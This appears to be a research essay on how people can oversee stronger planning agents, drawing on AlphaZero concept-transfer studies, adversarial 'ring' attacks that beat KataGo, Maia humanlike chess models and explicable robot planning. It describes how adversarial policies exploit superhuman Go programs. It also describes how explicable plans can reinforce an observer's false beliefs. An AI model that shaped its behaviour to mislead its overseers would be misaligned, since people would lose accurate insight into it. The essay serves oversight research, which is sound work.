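An overseer who can forecast an agent's next moves still needs a reason to approve or stop them. To judge a stronger planner's moves, people may have to learn new ideas, though some of the planner's ideas will be familiar. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can be read from AlphaZero's network, which was trained without human games. But Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found such concepts harder to detect in the deeper layers of another strong chess network. Detection accuracy for ideas like control of the centre fell from as high as 85 per cent in the early layers to between 50 and 65 per cent in the deeper ones. The deeper layers might use ideas that people lack, or hold the human ones in a less detectable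 form.

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to extract ideas from AlphaZero that people lack and teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

They represented a concept as a list of weights, v, one for each number in a layer of the network. If z is the layer's activity for some position, the concept's strength there is v · z, which means multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results. AlphaZero's search chooses one line of play and rejects others, so the researchers looked for weights that satisfied

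v · z(chosen line, move t) ≥ v · z(rejected line, move t)

at every move t. If the plan was to prevent something, they reversed the inequality. They also kept the weights as small as possible in total, which sets most of them to zero.

Suppose a layer has only three numbers, (2, 5, 1) on the chosen line and (4, 1, 1) on the rejected one. The weights (0, 1, 0) give strengths of 5 and 1, so the second number may represent what the chosen line achieves. Many weights can fit a single pair of lines by accident, so the researchers used several rejected lines that branched off at different moves.

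To find advanced concepts, the researchers chose positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. They then applied two filters. The first tested whether each concept could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20 per cent of the concept's positions. They trained this student on some of the positions and tested it on others. For comparison, they also trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts.

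The second filter kept a concept only if patterns in AlphaZero's games could reproduce the concept's weights better than patterns in human games could. It removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts, leaving fewer than 18 of every 1,000 original concepts. Passing this filter is good evidence that an idea is rare in human play, but people might know the idea and seldom get to use it.

One of the puzzles shows why such ideas are hard to follow. The grandmaster chose to move a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first puts the bishop on g5, Black chases it away by moving a pawn to h6, and the bishop retreats to e3. The pawn move weakens the shelter around Black's king, so several moves later White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and stand better. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn were still on h7. Someone watching could easily take the bishop's detour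 for a wasted move.

Each grandmaster worked on three or four concepts. They first tried four puzzles per concept, then saw AlphaZero's lines for those puzzles, then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody described the concepts to them in words. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
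| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, but the changes vary so much between concepts that it should be at least 0.3. The improvement is still larger than chance would usually produce, though by a smaller margin than the paper suggests.

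The study had no control group of grandmasters, which makes their improvement harder to interpret. Each concept had only a few puzzles, which the researchers divided at random, so the later ones may have been easier. The grandmasters may also have just learned to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but think that players who routinely look for hidden ideas would be less susceptible to it. Having a second group of grandmasters study AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles would have tested this possibility directly, and the study did make that comparison for its machine students.

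Even after the lesson, the best players in the world disagreed with AlphaZero on more than half the puzzles. Schut and colleagues had trouble describing what the puzzles for a given concept had in common, so a grandmaster who had learned the concept might be unable to explain it to anyone else. The experiment gives some reason to hope that experts can learn from a stronger planner's examples, but an overseer would usually have less time and less talent than these players when judging the planner's moves.

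### Advice for ordinary players

Chess programs have been stronger than any person for decades, yet *Discovering High-Quality Chess Puzzles with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that few researchers have tried to use the programs' knowledge for teaching. A program's advice often assumes that the player can continue as well as the program would, so the best move on the board may be bad advice for someone who can't find the moves that should follow it. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) concludes that the lines programs recommend often exceed most players' cognitive abilities, so the evaluations have limited practical value.

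The help people need also depends on their skill. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026) studies when a stronger program should step in and choose a move for a weaker player. In a preliminary analysis, the program tended to step in for low-skilled players when the opponent's king was weak, but not for high-skilled players. The researchers suggest that high-skilled players already know how to finish such an attack.

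Testing whether advice teaches anything requires the kind of control that the grandmaster study lacked. In *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (2026), each participant gets ten puzzles without guidance, ten with a strategy written by a person and ten with one written by a language model. The puzzles rotate between conditions, so an easy set can't favour one kind of guidance. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) adds a placebo. Learners receive recommended moves with no explanation, a useful explanation or one with no useful content, which would show whether people benefit from the content or just from having something to read. Either design could also test whether people can supervise a stronger player, if researchers included some bad advice and measured how often participants rejected it.

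### Strong programs that lose to bad play

People often accept a stronger player's move without understanding it, and in most positions they are right to. The best-documented exception comes from the board game Go. Players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture a group of their opponent's stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, an open-source program trained much like AlphaZero, plays far better than any person.

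Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo. The opponent could query KataGo's network during training but could not see its weights. KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which made it much stronger than the best human players. The opponent won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against this version of KataGo, but lost to human amateurs.

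The opponent wins by getting KataGo to build a ring of stones, then surrounding and capturing the ring. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent. The estimate often falls sharply only one move before the capture, when it is too late to save the stones. An overseer who relied on the program's confidence would have almost no warning. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, argues that researchers have paid too little attention to whether artificial players can recognise when their analysis is unreliable.

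KataGo did better with more time, but it still lost 36 of 50 games when searching ten million positions per move, which takes more than an hour on good home hardware. In the forgotten chess puzzles, by contrast, the full Leela engine recovers the right move once it has enough time to search.

People can understand this weakness and exploit it. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the method from the opponent's games and used it without a computer's help. He beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90 per cent of their games, and also won after giving it a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose. Players had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had found the flaw before another learned agent revealed it.

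Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three repairs. The first was already part of KataGo's training, which had begun to include positions from the ring attack. For the second, the researchers trained an attacker and a defender in turn for nine rounds. Both repairs protected well against the attacks that the program had trained on, so the researchers trained new attackers:

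| Repair | New attack | Positions examined per move by the defender | Games won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions added to training | Tricks KataGo into giving away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions added to training | A larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | The last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |

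Training the last of these attackers took less than 5 per cent of the computing power used to train the defender. For the third repair, Tseng and colleagues built a Go program around a transformer to test whether the usual network design caused the weakness. It also lost to ring attacks. They now suspect the cause is self-play training, in which a program plays only against opponents that share its weaknesses.

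People see the rings as much alike and find them about equally easy to defend against. A novice could learn the danger from a short explanation, while KataGo did not reliably learn it from many training games. So a much weaker player could in principle correct KataGo in these positions. But the novice would have to know about the danger beforehand and overrule a program that estimated its chance of winning at 99 per cent.

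That would be difficult, because strong players have good reasons to defer to such programs. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human player, played three games against KataGo with a head start of two stones. *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (Yangcheng Evening News, 2026) reports that he spends more than ten hours a day with Go programs, and that 37.5 per cent of his moves match their recommendations, compared with an average of 28.5 per cent. Even so, the third move of the first game took him completely by surprise. He said it made all his preparation worthless, and he lost.

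Shin won the second game, and the same newspaper's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) describes the psychological problem he faced. If a program starts a fight or leaves one of its groups undefended, people assume it has already worked out the answer, so they avoid the fight. Shin mostly avoided such fights and protected his lead. *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (Guancha, 2026) reports that he also won the third game, and with it the match. His caution was sensible against normal play, but the same assumption would lead someone to overlook a ring that KataGo really had left in danger.

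The weakness may remain despite the repairs. In August 2026 the former world champion Ke Jie said that people could now beat the best programs by playing as if they were stupid (Sanyan Finance, 2026, *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式*). This was a livestream remark and the article describes no games, so it is much weaker evidence than Tseng's experiments.

### Programs trained to play like people

If people misjudge a planner because it plans differently than they do, one solution is to build a planner that makes humanlike choices. Maia, a family of nine chess networks described in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020), is based on AlphaZero's design but was trained on human games from Lichess instead of self-play. Each network was trained on games by players at a different rating level, from 1100 to 1900.

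The least accurate pairing was the network for 1900-rated players predicting the moves of 1100-rated ones. It was right 46 per cent of the time, matching the best result from any version of Stockfish or Leela at any human level tested. A later version, *Maia-2* (2024), covers all levels with a single network trained on 169 million games.

This resemblance makes Maia a weaker player. It doesn't use tree search, which makes chess programs much stronger, because search made it worse at predicting people's moves. A player rated 1900, the top of Maia's range, could expect to score about 0.02 points per game against the Leela bot that plays without search, which is rated about 2600. A planner limited to choices that ordinary players would make can't help much with problems those players can't solve.

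Playing like a person doesn't make a program easy to predict, either. Maia, a network trained on millions of human games, predicts somewhat more than 50 per cent of people's moves correctly, according to *Modeling the Centaur* (2024). That is impressive with more than 30 moves to choose from, but Maia still gets nearly half of them wrong. Chung's forecaster did much better with MuZero's plan, though in a different game. For forecasting, access to a program's plan may help more than a humanlike style.

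Maia's likeness to people is also incomplete. *Modeling the Centaur* uses Maia in place of a person in a human-machine team, and checks whether it has known human biases. Like people, Maia favours captures and checks. People also tend to overlook backward moves, but Maia avoided them no more than Leela did. *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (2025) notes that Maia does not explicitly model the thinking behind human moves. A person who sees Maia play a familiar attacking move may assume it has the usual reasons for that move, though it was trained only to predict what people play.

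### Plans chosen to match expectations

Researchers in robotics have tried a more selective approach, in which a robot plans for itself but favours plans that an observer would expect, called explicable plans. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) defines a plan's explicability by its distance from the nearest plan that the observer expects. In *Explicablility as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior* (2016), people mark each of the robot's actions as expected or unexpected. A plan with eight expected actions out of ten scores 0.8. A program then learns to estimate such scores for new plans.

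Suppose a robot can reach a room by a corridor that takes 10 steps or by another that takes 14. An observer wrongly believes that a locked door blocks the short corridor, and so expects the robot to take the long one. If the designer counts surprising the observer as 5 extra steps, the short route totals 10 + 5 = 15 steps and the long one 14, so the robot takes the long one. If surprise counts as only 3 extra steps, the short route totals 13 and the robot takes that.

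*Balancing Explicability and Explanation in Human-Aware Planning* (2017) defines an explicable plan so that it must work in the robot's own model of the world but can be less efficient than the robot's best plan. *Generating Active Explicable Plans in Human-Robot Teaming* (2021) weighs efficiency against explicability, and also allows for the observer's expectations to change as the robot moves. Sometimes the robot can't do what people expect, for example if they expect it to take the long corridor and that corridor is actually the blocked one.

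The method can also mislead the observer, because the robot's behaviour now supports a false belief. An observer who sees the robot take the long corridor has more reason to think that the short one is locked. The next time speed matters, the observer may send someone the long way round, or fail to foresee that the robot will take the short cut. This risk follows from the definition and requires no intention to deceive, since the robot is only avoiding actions that would surprise the observer.

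*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2018) suggests a more honest alternative, in which the robot corrects the observer's model. The robot would tell the observer that the door is open and then take the short corridor. This works well for a single door, but an explanation of AlphaZero's bishop move to g5 would have to include a pawn weakness, a queen sacrifice and the long-term advantage that follows. Even world champions found such ideas hard to learn.
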